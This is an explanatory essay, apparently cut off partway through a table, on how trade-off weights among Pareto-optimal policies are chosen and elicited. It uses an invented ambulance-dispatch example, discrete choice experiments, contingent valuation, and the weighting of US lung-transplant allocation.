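# Whose trade-off weights should choose among Pareto-optimal policies, and how to elicit them

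## Why a Pareto front leaves a choice to be made

Multi-objective decision-making is the study of choices in which several goals count and no single option is best on all of them. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir whose operators want hydroelectric power, water for irrigation and a low risk of flooding. A policy is a rule for what an agent does in each situation; the agent may be a program, an allocation formula or an institution. An objective is a measured outcome that people use to compare policies. A trade-off weight is the value of one unit of an objective relative to one unit of another.

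Calculation can rule out some policies, often many, but it usually leaves several, and choosing one of these over another means doing worse on at least one objective. Somebody has to decide how much of one objective is worth giving up for another. A common proposal is to ask people, using survey methods that economists built for goods with no market price. But the answers may not measure anything dependable, and it is unclear whose answers ought to count.

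### Dominance and the front

Suppose an agent dispatches ambulances in a region with one city and scattered remote districts. Its designers can choose from five policies, each scored from 0 to 100 on speed (how quickly crews reach callers overall) and on coverage of the remote districts. The invented scores, with speed first, are A (90, 20), B (75, 55), C (50, 65), D (20, 90) and E (60, 50).

Most ambulance-planning models maximise the number of people served regardless of where they live, which favours people in cities, according to CWI, the Dutch research institute for mathematics and computer science. Jagtenberg and Mason point out in *Improving fairness in ambulance planning by time sharing* that several plans can be almost equally good overall yet cover different regions, so a planner who picks the top one may be making an arbitrary choice about who gets an ambulance in time.

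One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. B dominates E, since 75 is more than 60 and 55 is more than 50, so nobody who wants both speed and coverage has a reason to run E while B is available. A, B, C and D make up the Pareto front, the set of policies that no available policy dominates.

Dominance cannot narrow the choice any further. Moving from A to B loses 15 points of speed and gains 35 points of coverage, and the scores alone cannot determine whether that is a good trade. Hayes and colleagues explain that any two policies can be ordered when there is one objective, but several objectives give only a partial ordering, so finding the best policy requires extra information about priorities. Some people will not supply that information when asked. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*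 (Drago, Mussi and colleagues, 2026) lets a human judge answer that two options are incomparable, and treats that answer as a rational response to conflicting objectives, whereas the usual practice is to discard it.

A policy on the front is also not necessarily better than one off it. E is off the front only because B dominates it. Neither A nor D dominates E, and a person who values a point of speed and a point of coverage equally will rate A, D and E the same.

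### What a weighted sum picks, and what it never picks

The standard way to finish the job is to add the objectives up. Choose a number w between 0 and 1, give each policy the score w × speed + (1 − w) × coverage, and run the policy with the highest score. At three values of w the results are:

| Policy | Speed | Coverage | w = 0.8 | w = 0.5 | w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 20 | **76** | 55 | 34 |
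| B | 75 | 55 | 71 | **65** | 59 |
| C | 50 | 65 | 53 | 57.5 | 62 |
| D | 20 | 90 | 34 | 55 | **76** |
| E | 60 | 50 | 58 | 55 | 52 |

The switch points come from setting two scores equal. A and B tie when 90w + 20(1 − w) = 75w + 55(1 − w), which reduces to 15w = 35(1 − w), so w = 35/50 = 0.70. B and D tie when 55w = 35(1 − w), so w = 35/90, or about 0.389. A therefore scores highest when w is above 0.70, B when w is between 0.389 and 0.70, and D when w is below 0.389.

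No value of w makes C the best policy, because C beats B only if w is below 0.286 and beats D only if w is above 0.455. C is still on the Pareto front because it scores 65 on coverage and 50 on speed, and no other policy does at least as well on both.

To see why, suppose B runs on 60 per cent of days and D on the other 40 per cent. The average result is (53, 69), which is better than C on both objectives and so has a higher weighted sum at every w. But the mixture's weighted sum is an average, 0.6 times B's plus 0.4 times D's, and an average cannot exceed the larger of its parts. So at every w, either B or D scores higher than C. The argument works even if nobody would permit such a mixture. On a graph, C sits in a dent behind the straight line from B to D, and maximising a weighted sum never selects a point in a dent. Liao, Feng and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *The Operable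 Pareto Front*, a paper on scheduling drones that carry computing equipment, where discrete choices and an uneven curve of flying costs put such dents in the front.

This matters because someone could sensibly want C. Suppose the health authority requires at least 60 for remote coverage. Only C and D pass, and C then wins for any w above 0.455. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)* (2024), written for British officials, classes a weighted sum without such a floor as compensatory, meaning that good performance on one criterion can make up for poor performance on another. The guide suggests absolute minimums as a partial remedy.

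Another remedy is to change the formula to the Tchebycheff rule, which takes each policy's shortfall from the best score on each objective, multiplies it by a weight, and picks the policy whose largest weighted shortfall is smallest. With 90 as the best score on both objectives and weights of 0.4 on speed and 0.6 on coverage, the largest weighted shortfalls are 42 for A, 21 for B, 16 for C and 28 for D, so C wins. *A Single Deep Preference-Conditioned Policy for Learning Pareto Coverage Sets* (Kubo, Nakanishi and Ishii, 2026) uses a smoothed version of this rule and proves, for problems where policies may randomise, that every point on the front can be reached with some setting of the weights.

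Mixtures are sometimes available. Jagtenberg and Mason propose sharing time between good plans in the interest of fairness. If the ambulance service accepts the 60/40 split, C is no longer on the front. But there are reasons to refuse. Röpke, Reymond and colleagues (2025) observe in *Divide and Conquer* that people often prefer deterministic policies for safety, accountability or interpretability. Also, a caller in a remote district on one of B's days gets B's service, whatever the monthly average. Mixing would not remove the need to choose, either. The front would become two straight edges, from A to B and from B to D, with infinitely many points on them. At w = 35/90 every mixture of B and D ties, and the smallest change to w makes the agent choose either B alone or D alone.

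Despite these drawbacks, people still use weighted sums, largely because they are convenient. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that many recent methods still rely on linear weighting, partly because it lets engineers reuse single-objective algorithms. But linear weighting makes a strong assumption about people. As Röpke (2026) explains in *Thinking in Trade-Offs*, it assumes that the rate at which someone would exchange one objective for another stays the same however much of each they already have. Röpke adds that studies of travellers, patients and farmers consistently find otherwise.

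### A weight is a rate of exchange

At w = 0.70, a point of speed is worth 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33, points of coverage. This does not mean that speed is 70 per cent of what matters. The step from A to B trades the two objectives at the same rate (35 points of coverage against 15 of speed). Keeney (2002), in *Common Mistakes in Making Value Trade-Offs*, defines a value trade-off in the same terms, as the gain on one objective that makes up for a loss on another.

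A rate of exchange depends on its units. Suppose the analysts start reporting coverage on a scale from 0 to 10, while the ambulances stay where they are. With equal weights, A now scores 46 and B 40.25, whereas B scored higher on the old scale. Anyone who wants to keep the same trade-off has to give each new point of coverage ten times the weight of an old one. Equal weights are therefore a substantive choice, even though they sound neutral, because the trade-off they imply depends on the scale.

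The range of the options also matters, because analysts often rescale each criterion so that the worst option scores 0 and the best scores 100. Each point is then a hundredth of the gap between them. In the ambulance case, both objectives happen to run from 20 to 90, which hides the effect of the range on the weights. If a new station raised A's coverage from 20 to 50, the coverage gap would shrink from 70 to 40. Each rescaled point would then stand for less real coverage, so a person whose values had not changed would have to give coverage a lower weight.

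British government guidance, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* (updated in May 2024), therefore forbids officials to derive weights from importance alone. In one example, safety is very important to a family choosing a car, but if all the cars on their list are about equally safe, safety should get a low weight because it hardly helps them choose. Parnell and Trainor (2009) report that many analysts who do not know the underlying theory base weights on importance. In a worked example from the guidance, a small change in the weights on four criteria, from 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent to 20, 60, 10 and 10, swaps the top two options.

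Asking residents to rate the importance of remote coverage from one to ten doesn't produce a usable weight, even if they answer honestly. The question has to specify how much remote coverage is being traded for how much of another objective, as choice experiments do.

### Weights before the search, or after it

In the older workflow, an engineer sets the weights first. In reinforcement learning, where an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, the engineer combines all the objectives into one reward, trains the agent, looks at what it does and adjusts the weights until the behaviour seems acceptable. Hayes and colleagues call this semi-blind. The engineer sees only the policies that a few guesses produce, and good guesses are hard to make because behaviour need not change in proportion to the weights. For the ambulance agent, raising w from 0.45 to 0.65 changes nothing, while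 raising it from 0.69 to 0.71 cuts remote coverage from 55 to 20. Hayes and colleagues also object that whoever sets the reward is making assumptions about what the real decision-makers want, a government in the reservoir case, and they do not think engineers should carry that responsibility in important decisions.

The alternative is to compute the front first and let people choose from it. The algorithm of Röpke, Reymond and colleagues repeatedly searches for a policy that beats a given reference point on every objective. If it finds one, it adds the policy to the front, and if not, it rules out that part of the space. It stops when no undiscovered policy could be further from the front than a set tolerance. A council can then look at (90, 20) and (75, 55) and argue about ambulances rather than w. The drawback is the amount of computation, since the number of searches can grow exponentially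 with the number of objectives.

More recent systems let users make the choice even later. Kubo and colleagues train one policy that takes the weights as an input, so a user can change them after training. Liao and colleagues do something similar for their drones. Changing the balance between delay and energy takes 0.41 seconds, whereas the older methods need a new optimisation or training run.

For public decisions, choosing late looks clearly better, because people can see what they are giving up. Fixing the trade-off rates early does little harm where they are already known, for instance when every objective has a market price. But none of these methods finds out what the weights should be. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) trains an agent on human comparisons, but the judges are given a weight vector at the start and decide which behaviour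 is better under it.

Choosing from a finished front still involves a trade-off. A council that picks B implicitly values a point of speed at between 0.64 and 2.33 points of coverage. If it picks C, no constant exchange rate between the two can explain the choice, so an analyst who fits a linear model to the council's decisions will misjudge its preferences.

### Whose rate of exchange

This leaves open whose weights to use. In *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, Baum (2020) considers the general form of this problem for AI systems meant to follow society's views. Baum argues that society has no single aggregate view, so designers have to make three decisions at the outset. A process for consulting people cannot settle who takes part in it, because someone must first decide whom to consult. Baum's example is women's suffrage, which in the United States and elsewhere came about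 when men voted for it.

Standing is the question of whose values count. For the ambulance agent, the group might be everyone in the region or only the people who pay for the service, and it might or might not include children and people not yet born.

Measurement is the question of how to find out the values of each member of that group. Surveys and records of past behaviour are two ways to do this, and they may give different results.

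Aggregation is the question of how to combine the members' values into one. If 60 city residents want w = 0.8 and 40 people in remote districts want w = 0.3, a majority vote selects policy A, while averaging the weights gives 0.6, which selects policy B.

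## How choice experiments and contingent valuation produce weights

Economists mostly use two kinds of survey to measure trade-off weights. In a discrete choice experiment (DCE), people choose repeatedly between options that differ on several attributes, and analysts work out which weights best explain the choices. In contingent valuation, people say whether they would pay a stated sum for some change, such as cleaner air over a city. Carson and Czajkowski, in *The Discrete Choice Experiment Approach to Environmental Contingent Valuation*, treat the DCE as one form of contingent valuation, though many economists now reserve that term for surveys that price a single change. Both methods rely on what people say, which may differ from what they do, but they can cover untried policies.

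### Designing the choices

DCEs are now routine in health research. *The Evolving Landscape of Discrete Choice Experiments in Health Economics* (Nouwens, Marceta and colleagues, 2025) found 1,279 papers from 2018 to 2023, and reports that researchers too often omit details of the design and of validity tests. *Application of Discrete Choice Experiment in Health Care* lists twelve steps, from identifying the choice people face to drawing conclusions for policy. The early steps most affect what the weights mean.

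Designers first pick the attributes. "Coverage of 55" means nothing to a resident, so an ambulance survey might describe coverage as the share of remote callers whom a crew reaches within 20 minutes. If the survey doesn't mention cost, some respondents will assume that better coverage means higher taxes, and their dislike of taxes will make them appear to value coverage less than they do. Helter and Boehler (2016) warn in *Developing attributes for discrete choice experiments in health* that an inappropriate set of attributes may misguide decision-makers, and they found that health researchers' methods for choosing attributes vary considerably.

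Designers next set the levels, the values that each attribute can take. If speed and coverage can each be 20, 55 or 90, there are nine possible policies and 36 possible pairs. In 27 of those pairs one policy dominates the other, so people's choices there provide no information about trade-offs. Only the other nine pairs require people to give up some speed for coverage, or the reverse. Six attributes with three levels each would produce 729 possible policies, too many to compare, so designers select a subset in which the attributes vary independently enough for analysts to separate their effects. Each respondent then answers a series of questions. Carson and Czajkowski recall that a 1994 study asked 16 questions with three alternatives each, which economists at the time thought was an impossible amount of data to collect.

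Many surveys also let people reject all the alternatives. In *Public preferences for preventative dental care*, a DCE in China, respondents could choose option A, option B or "neither", and the analysts estimated a separate constant for the value of "neither". An ambulance service has to run some policy, so here "neither" would have to mean keeping the present one. Without that option, a resident who prefers the present policy to both proposals must still pick one of them, and the council won't learn of that preference.

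### From choices to coefficients

The standard statistical model goes back to the economist Daniel McFadden. According to Econlib's *Daniel L. McFadden*, it began in 1965, when a Berkeley graduate student asked for help with data on where California's highway department had chosen to put freeways.

The model assumes that each option gives a person some amount of utility, and that the person picks the option with the most. Utility has two parts, U = V + e. V is the part that analysts can explain from the attributes. For the ambulance policies, V = b₁ × speed + b₂ × coverage, and the survey is used to estimate the coefficients b₁ and b₂. The error term e covers everything else, such as a bad memory of a late ambulance or a misread question. Carson and Hanemann (2005), in *Contingent Valuation*, describe two interpretations of e. In McFadden's, people know exactly what they prefer, but the analyst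 can't observe all of it. In an older one, from the psychologist Thurstone, the choices themselves are partly random. A single choice from each person is not enough to tell which interpretation is right.

If the error terms are independent and follow a certain bell-like curve (the extreme value distribution), the probability that someone chooses B over A has a simple form, the logit:

P(B) = exp(V of B) / [exp(V of A) + exp(V of B)]

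Suppose the coefficients are 0.04 per point of speed and 0.05 per point of coverage. Then policy A, at (90, 20), has V = 3.6 + 1.0 = 4.6, and policy B, at (75, 55), has V = 3.0 + 2.75 = 5.75. The difference is 1.15, so the model predicts that about 76 per cent of people will choose B.

Estimation runs the same calculation backwards. Suppose 76 per cent of respondents choose B over A, and 61 per cent choose B over D, which scores (20, 90). The logarithm of the odds is 1.15 for the first question and 0.45 for the second, and the logit makes these equal to the differences in V:

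- −15b₁ + 35b₂ = 1.15
- 55b₁ − 35b₂ = 0.45

Adding the two equations gives 40b₁ = 1.60, so b₁ = 0.04 and b₂ = 0.05. In a real survey with dozens of questions, no coefficients will fit every answer exactly, so analysts use the ones that make the observed choices most probable, a method called maximum likelihood.

A well-known flaw of the logit is that it fixes the odds between two options no matter what else is available, a property called the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose the council offers a second version of A that differs only in the colour of the vehicles. People who liked A should split between the two versions, leaving B with its 76 per cent. The logit instead predicts 61 per cent for B and 19 per cent for each version of A. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the property "quite unrealistic in many choice situations"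 and proposed a model without it. The property matters little in a survey that offers two options at a time, but it can distort a forecast of how people would divide among all the policies on a front.

### The ratio is the weight

The trade-off weight is the ratio of the two coefficients. A point of speed adds 0.04 to utility and a point of coverage adds 0.05, so a point of speed is worth 0.04/0.05 = 0.8 points of coverage. In the weighted sum, the weight on speed is w = 0.04/(0.04 + 0.05) = 0.444. B scores highest when w is between 0.389 and 0.70, so it scores highest under these residents' weights.

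The estimate's margin of error may be wide enough to affect the choice of policy. *Discrete choice experiment to investigate preferences for psychological intervention in cardiac rehabilitation* gives confidence intervals for its ratios, and the ambulance analysts should do the same. If each coefficient has a standard error of 0.005 and the two errors are unrelated, the 95 per cent interval for the ratio runs from about 0.55 to 1.05, which puts w between about 0.35 and 0.51. D wins if w is below 0.389, so the survey would favour B without ruling D out.

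The size of the coefficients depends on how noisy the choices are, but their ratio does not. In *The Multinomial Logit Model*, the variance of the error term is π²/(6μ²), where μ is the scale, so a larger μ means less noise. Analysts can estimate only the product of μ and the preference parameters, not each separately. If the same residents answered while distracted and μ fell by half, the estimated coefficients would be 0.02 and 0.025, and the predicted share for B would drop from 76 to 64 per cent. If μ instead doubled, the share would rise to 91 per cent, but w is 0.444 in all three cases.

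So a group with small coefficients may care little about the attributes, or may have answered carelessly. Comparing ratios of coefficients between groups avoids this problem.

### When people disagree

The model so far gives everyone the same coefficients. Greene's *Discrete Choice Modeling* lists this among the faults of the basic logit, calling the model "insufficiently heterogeneous". Two common extensions let coefficients differ. In a mixed logit, they vary from person to person according to a distribution, and analysts estimate its centre and spread. In a latent class model, the population consists of a few groups, and analysts estimate each group's size and coefficients. *Public Preferences for Exit Strategies From COVID-19 Lockdown in Germany* used latent classes because the basic logit does not account for differences in preference.

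Both extensions require awkward assumptions. If the coverage coefficient follows a normal curve with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.03, the model implies that about 5 per cent of residents want remote districts to have worse coverage. With latent classes, the analyst has to choose the number of groups.

Some respondents may decide every question by a single attribute. For example, a resident who always picks the faster policy would choose A over B. That choice shows that a point of speed is worth more than 2.33 points of coverage to this person, but their answers set no upper limit on its value. The same answers could come from a large but finite weight on speed, a refusal to consider coverage at all, or a shortcut to finish the survey quickly.

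Such people can also distort the estimate of everyone else's weight. Suppose 20 per cent of the sample always picks the faster policy, and the rest choose according to the coefficients 0.04 and 0.05. The share choosing B over A falls to 61 per cent, while the share choosing B over D rises to 69 per cent. Solving the two equations again gives w = 0.545, a rate of exchange that nobody in the sample holds. If 40 per cent always pick the faster policy, w is about 0.81 and the survey selects policy A, even though the weights of the other 60 per cent still select B. A latent class model could separate the two groups, but the council would still have to decide how to choose one policy from two sets of weights.

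### A choice experiment on AI ethics

Carroll, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The User-first Approach to AI Ethics*, used a discrete choice experiment (DCE) to find out which ethical principles people want in AI systems. They recruited 829 adults through two online survey platforms (246 in the United States, 228 in Germany, 205 in China and 150 in Australia). The attributes were 11 principles from an earlier review of 84 ethics frameworks. Respondents saw each principle as two or three short claims, such as "User data is secure & protected" for privacy.

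Each person imagined a medical diagnosis and treatment, a bank loan application, or a course of education, then made 11 choices between two AI systems. Each system was described by four of the principles, which software picked at random because a perfectly balanced design was not feasible. The systems had no prices and the principles had no levels, so each principle was either listed or not.

The coefficients below are relative to solidarity, which the researchers set at zero. The last four columns come from a latent class model and use the researchers' labels. Non-maleficence means avoiding harm, and beneficence means doing good.

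| Principle | Everyone | Privacy-centric (13%) | Balanced moderates (32%) | Ethically disengaged (47%) | Safety conscious (8%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 0.23 | 1.57 | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| Justice and fairness | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.59 | 0.03 | 0.54 |
| Transparency | 0.16 | 0.41 | 0.42 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Trust | 0.15 | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.04 | 0.64 |
| Non-maleficence | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 2.08 |
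| Responsibility | 0.12 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| Dignity | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Beneficence | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Freedom and autonomy | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Sustainability | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.34 |
| Solidarity | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Privacy came first overall, but the effect is small. If two systems differ only in that one offers privacy and the other offers solidarity, the basic model predicts that 56 per cent of people will choose privacy. That model fits the data only slightly better than random guessing. The latent class model fits better and shows large differences between groups. In the same comparison, it predicts that 83 per cent of the privacy-centric group would choose privacy, against about half of the largest group.

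Priorities also varied by setting and country. Non-maleficence mattered more than average in medicine, and justice and fairness came first in finance. Australians put far more weight than average on privacy and non-maleficence, and Chinese respondents put far less. Nearly all the Chinese coefficients were smaller, which noisier answers could partly explain. But justice and transparency also ranked above privacy in China, and noise alone would not change the order. Respondents' attitudes to AI and knowledge of it made no significant difference.

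Carroll and colleagues interpret the largest group, 47 per cent of the sample, as people who don't engage with ethical details and may trust institutions to oversee AI, since only responsibility clearly affected their choices. They take this as support for regulation and legal liability. But people who click at random also produce coefficients near zero, so the finding is weak evidence about what this group wants.

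The coefficients also can't be read as rates of exchange, because their zero point is arbitrary. Every system showed exactly four principles, so adding the same amount to all 11 coefficients would leave every prediction unchanged. Privacy's coefficient is about 1.3 times that of justice with solidarity set to zero, but it would be about 1.5 times with dignity set to zero. A designer can conclude that people would rather have privacy than justice on the list, but not how much privacy they would give up for a given gain in fairness. Measuring that would take a survey that shows principles at different levels, such as different error rates for different groups.

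The researchers acknowledge other limits. The model treats the principles as separate, though a breach of privacy can also be a harm. The survey described only good features, never violations, and respondents did not have to consider whether a developer's claims were true. The mixed logit fitted worse than the basic logit, and the researchers set its results aside. The basic model is a special case of the mixed one, so this should not happen when estimation works properly.

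### Pricing a change with contingent valuation

A contingent valuation survey begins with a scenario. Carson and Hanemann say it should describe the present situation, the proposed change, who would carry it out and how people would pay for it. Suppose the ambulance service now runs policy E, at (60, 50), and could move to B if a regional tax funded better dispatch software and more crews. Respondents would value the whole programme, including the tax and the agency in charge, not just faster ambulances.

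The means of payment must be believable and should be compulsory. If the survey proposes a voluntary donation, people who want the service can say yes and later decline to pay. A tax or a compulsory charge on a bill removes that option. Carson and Hanemann recommend a single payment for something like a capital investment and a recurring one for a benefit that would disappear if payments stopped.

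The survey then asks about price. Early researchers used a bidding game, in which an interviewer kept raising or lowering the sum until the answer changed, but the final figure depended on the starting one. When researchers asked people to name their own maximum, many didn't answer. The now-standard format, which Bishop and Heberlein introduced in 1979, is a single yes-or-no question: would you vote for this programme if it cost your household $40 a year? Researchers randomly assign people different prices, so the answers show how support falls as the price rises.

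Willingness to pay is the largest sum a person would give up for the change, so a yes at $40 means it is at least $40. Fitting a logit to the answers is one way to estimate a typical value. With the earlier coefficients, moving from E to B adds 15 × 0.04 + 5 × 0.05 = 0.85 to utility. If each dollar of annual tax subtracts 0.02, support is 61 per cent at $20 and 32 per cent at $80. Support is half at the median willingness to pay, 0.85/0.02 = $42.50, which is again a ratio of coefficients.

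Another way avoids assuming any curve. Carson and Hanemann give results from a survey on preventing oil spills, with about 200 people at each price:

| Price | Share saying yes |
|---|---|
| $5 | 68.9% |
| $25 | 56.9% |
| $65 | 45.8% |
| $120 | 40.3% |
| $220 | 28.9% |

Support passes 50 per cent between $25 and $65, and a straight line between those points puts the median at about $50. For a cautious estimate of the mean, analysts assume that each person would pay only the highest price at which the data show that person's support. Carson and Hanemann report $85.39 on this basis. The mean is higher than the median because a minority would pay a great deal. It depends heavily on how much they would pay above $220, but respondents were not asked about prices that high. Fitting one popular curve to the responses can even give an infinite mean. The median shows what price would win a majority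 vote, while cost-benefit analysis uses the total, and therefore the mean. The survey results cannot determine whether a government should use the median or the mean.

One price for a whole programme gives no trade-off weight, because nobody can tell how much of the $42.50 was for speed. Researchers could ask separate groups about a programme that improves only speed and one that improves only coverage. If the median is $30 for 15 points of speed and $12.50 for 5 points of coverage, a point of speed is worth $2.00 and a point of coverage $2.50, so the ratio of speed to coverage is again 0.8.

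The ratio may depend on the order of the questions. In Carson and Hanemann's stylised example, people in Chicago would pay $100 for cleaner air at home and then $30 more for cleaner air in the Grand Canyon. Others, asked about the canyon first, would pay $60 for it and then $70 for Chicago. The ratio of Chicago's value to the canyon's is 3.3 in the first order and 1.2 in the second. Carson and Hanemann argue that ordinary economic theory predicts such effects, because each purchase leaves people with less money and may partly substitute for the next. Even if they are right, an analyst who needs one weight has to decide which order to use.

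### Paying for a gain or accepting a loss

Researchers can also ask for willingness to accept, the smallest compensation for which a person would give something up. This can differ from willingness to pay, and the gap can grow with the stakes. People can't pay more than they have, but the compensation they might require has no such limit. In one formula that Carson and Hanemann discuss, utility is the logarithm of income plus a fixed benefit from the service. For a household with an income of $30,000 and a benefit of 0.1, willingness to pay is about $2,850 and willingness to accept about $3,160. With a benefit of 1, the figures are about $19,000 and $51,500.

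The gap between willingness to accept and willingness to pay also depends on whether money can buy a replacement. If nothing can make up for a lost ambulance service, willingness to accept can be infinite while willingness to pay stays small. Kahneman and Tversky offered a different explanation, that people feel losses more strongly than gains. Carson and Hanemann cite a review that found roughly the same ratio between the two measures in surveys and in real transactions, so surveys alone don't explain the gap.

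This matters when a policy takes something away. Moving from B to A would cut remote coverage from 55 to 20. If remote residents have a right to their present service, the relevant sum is the compensation they would accept for losing it. Otherwise, it is what they would pay to keep it. Carson and Hanemann note that analysts often use willingness to pay in both cases, partly because questions about compensation are harder to ask convincingly, and that this can seriously understate a loss. The survey's designers therefore have to decide who is entitled to what before they write the question.

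### Which method, and whether to use money

A DCE is usually the better tool for choosing from a Pareto front. It gives rates of exchange between objectives, which a council can apply to any policy on the front, including one that engineers discover after the survey. Carson and Czajkowski add that a DCE costs less because it collects more information from each respondent, although enough separate yes-or-no surveys could in principle estimate the same things without question-order effects. However, a DCE requires more statistical assumptions, and Carson and Hanemann warn that the results are often sensitive to them. Contingent valuation makes more sense when the main question is whether one definite proposal, such as a new ambulance station for the region, is worth its cost.

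A Pareto front with only a few options may not require either method, because people can pick one directly. Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026), in *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, did roughly this with 777 people in the United States. In one question about an automated hiring system, the choices ranged from strong favouritism towards brunettes with otherwise correct results to no favouritism with highly incorrect results. The researchers removed a "no preference" answer after a pilot to encourage people to choose. Preferences depended heavily on the context, so a choice about hiring would be a poor guide to one about prison sentences.

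Finding the trade-off rate between two non-monetary objectives does not require putting a price on either. In a DCE with a cost attribute, dividing each objective's coefficient by the cost coefficient gives willingness to pay, as *Genomic testing to determine drug response* explains. Dividing one of those dollar values by the other cancels the cost coefficient and leaves the ratio of the two objectives' coefficients. Cost belongs in the survey if the policies differ in cost. Otherwise it adds another trade-off for people to consider, and some may object to it.

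Adding dollar values across people changes the result, because richer people can pay more. Suppose a city household would pay $24 for a point of speed and $6 for a point of coverage, while a poorer household in a remote district would pay $1 and $4. Their own values of w are 0.8 and 0.2, which average 0.5 and select B. The dollar totals are $25 for speed and $10 for coverage, which give w = 0.714 and select A. Carson and Hanemann reply that adding gains and losses across people requires a common unit, and that there is generally no good substitute for money.

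One compromise is to price options in public money. *Using a discrete choice experiments to explore societal preferences*, a study of drugs for rare diseases, used total cost to the government as its cost attribute. Respondents' own incomes then limit their answers less directly, but they no longer give up anything that is clearly theirs.

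## Asking about rules or about outcomes: the allocation of donor organs

A choice experiment on ambulances asks respondents about outcomes, such as how many remote callers a crew reaches in time. Surveys on organ allocation have often asked instead about the rule, such as which of two patients should come first. Analysts can turn either kind of answer into weights, but the weights mean different things. A rule weight is the number of points that a factor such as medical urgency earns a patient in the queue, while an outcome weight is a trade-off weight between overall outcomes, such as fewer deaths on the waiting list and shorter flights.

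Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, argue that when people are asked which patients should get priority, their answers mix their goals with their beliefs about how to achieve them. Suppose two people both want donated hearts to add as many years of life as possible. One would put the sickest patients first because she believes they gain most from a transplant. The other would not, because he believes many of them die soon after the operation. They disagree only about medicine, but a survey about which patients to prioritize would record a difference in values.

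Both approaches have been tried in the United States. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which writes the national allocation policies, asked people about the rule when it redesigned lung allocation, then used simulated outcomes to settle some of the numbers. For hearts, Zilberstein and colleagues asked about outcomes from the start.

### The composite score for lungs

The old lung policy sorted patients into classes and put distance from the donor hospital before medical urgency. OPTN's *Ethical Considerations of Continuous Distribution in Organ Allocation* explains that a patient just outside a zone ranked below a less sick patient inside it, no matter how sick the first patient became.

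The new policy, called continuous distribution, gives every patient a single score. Papalexopoulos, Alcorn and colleagues (2023), in *Applying Analytics to Design Lung Transplant Allocation Policy*, list its six attributes:

- medical urgency, based on life expectancy without a transplant
- post-transplant survival, based on life expectancy with one
- candidate biology, meaning how hard it is to find a compatible donor
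- being a child
- having been a living organ donor
- placement efficiency, based on the distance between the donor's hospital and the patient's

The score is a weighted sum. Each attribute has a rating between 0 and 1, and the weights add up to 100. Suppose urgency and survival carry 25 points each and placement efficiency carries 10. An adult rated 0.8, 0.5 and 1.0 on these three attributes gets 20 + 12.5 + 10 = 42.5 points. A sicker adult who is farther away, rated 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, gets 22.5 + 15 + 4 = 41.5. If placement efficiency carried only 5 points, the totals would be 37.5 and 39.5, and the sicker adult would rank higher.

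These are rule weights. Nobody can tell from the formula how many deaths an extra five points for urgency would prevent, because that depends on who is waiting and which organs arrive.

### Weights from paired comparisons

OPTN first tried to set the weights with the analytic hierarchy process (AHP), which the mathematician Thomas Saaty introduced in 1977. Participants saw two attributes at a time and decided which was more important for ranking patients, all else being equal. With six attributes, there are 15 pairs to compare. In the standard version of AHP, participants also say how many times more important the chosen attribute is, on a scale from 1 to 9.

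Suppose someone rates urgency as twice as important as survival and six times as important as nearness, and survival as three times as important as nearness. These answers fit together, since 2 × 3 = 6, and the weights are 60, 30 and 10 per cent. If the same person had said four instead of six, no set of weights would match all three answers, so the method has to find a compromise. With three attributes, it multiplies each attribute's ratios together (counting 1 for the comparison with itself), takes the cube root, and rescales the results to add up to 100:

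- Urgency: 1 × 2 × 4 = 8, with a cube root of 2.00 and a weight of 56 per cent
- Survival: 1/2 × 1 × 3 = 1.5, with a cube root of 1.14 and a weight of 32 per cent
- Nearness: 1/4 × 1/3 × 1 = 1/12, with a cube root of 0.44 and a weight of 12 per cent

With more attributes, Saaty's method uses the principal eigenvector of the table of ratios, which gives the same result in the three-attribute case. It also measures how inconsistent people's answers are, so analysts can ask them to reconsider.

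These questions, like the importance ratings that British guidance rules out, don't specify how large a difference in urgency or distance to consider. OPTN later had the same problem with blood type.

Nearly 200 people took part in the community exercise between August and October 2020, according to OPTN (2020). Transplant hospital staff made up 44 per cent of them, the patient group 31 per cent, and staff of the organisations that recover organs 9 per cent. Only 5 per cent were "general public/other". Many of the patients came from the Washington, D.C., area, because a committee member there had encouraged them to join. When asked about this, staff replied that informed participation mattered more than a very large sample. That is reasonable for such a technical exercise, but the sample was still unbalanced. Within the patient group, transplant recipients and their families outnumbered people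 still waiting and their families by about four to one.

Most groups put children and post-transplant survival near the top, and prior living donors and placement efficiency at the bottom. Staff at the organ recovery organisations ranked prior living donors first and candidate biology last, and they cared more than others about placement efficiency. The minutes suggest this was because sending samples across the country to check compatibility is troublesome.

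The community also disagreed with OPTN's own lung committee, a volunteer body that did the same exercise. The old policy's medical score divided the combined weight on urgency and survival 67 to 33. The committee wanted about 75 to 25, but every community group gave survival at least 44 per cent of that weight, and several were close to an even split. One attendee suspected that people were thinking of long-term survival, whereas the planned score counted only the first year after the transplant, so part of the disagreement may have been about what "survival" meant.

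The table compares the AHP results with the final weights set out in *Modify Lung Allocation by Blood Type* (Swanner, 2023). The old policy had no explicit weights, so its column shows estimates based on how it ranked patients. The AHP figures for prior living donors are what remains after subtracting those for the other five attributes.

| Attribute (per cent) | Old policy | Community | Committee, October 2020 | Final policy |
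|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical urgency | 7 | 17.9 | 28.5 | 25 |
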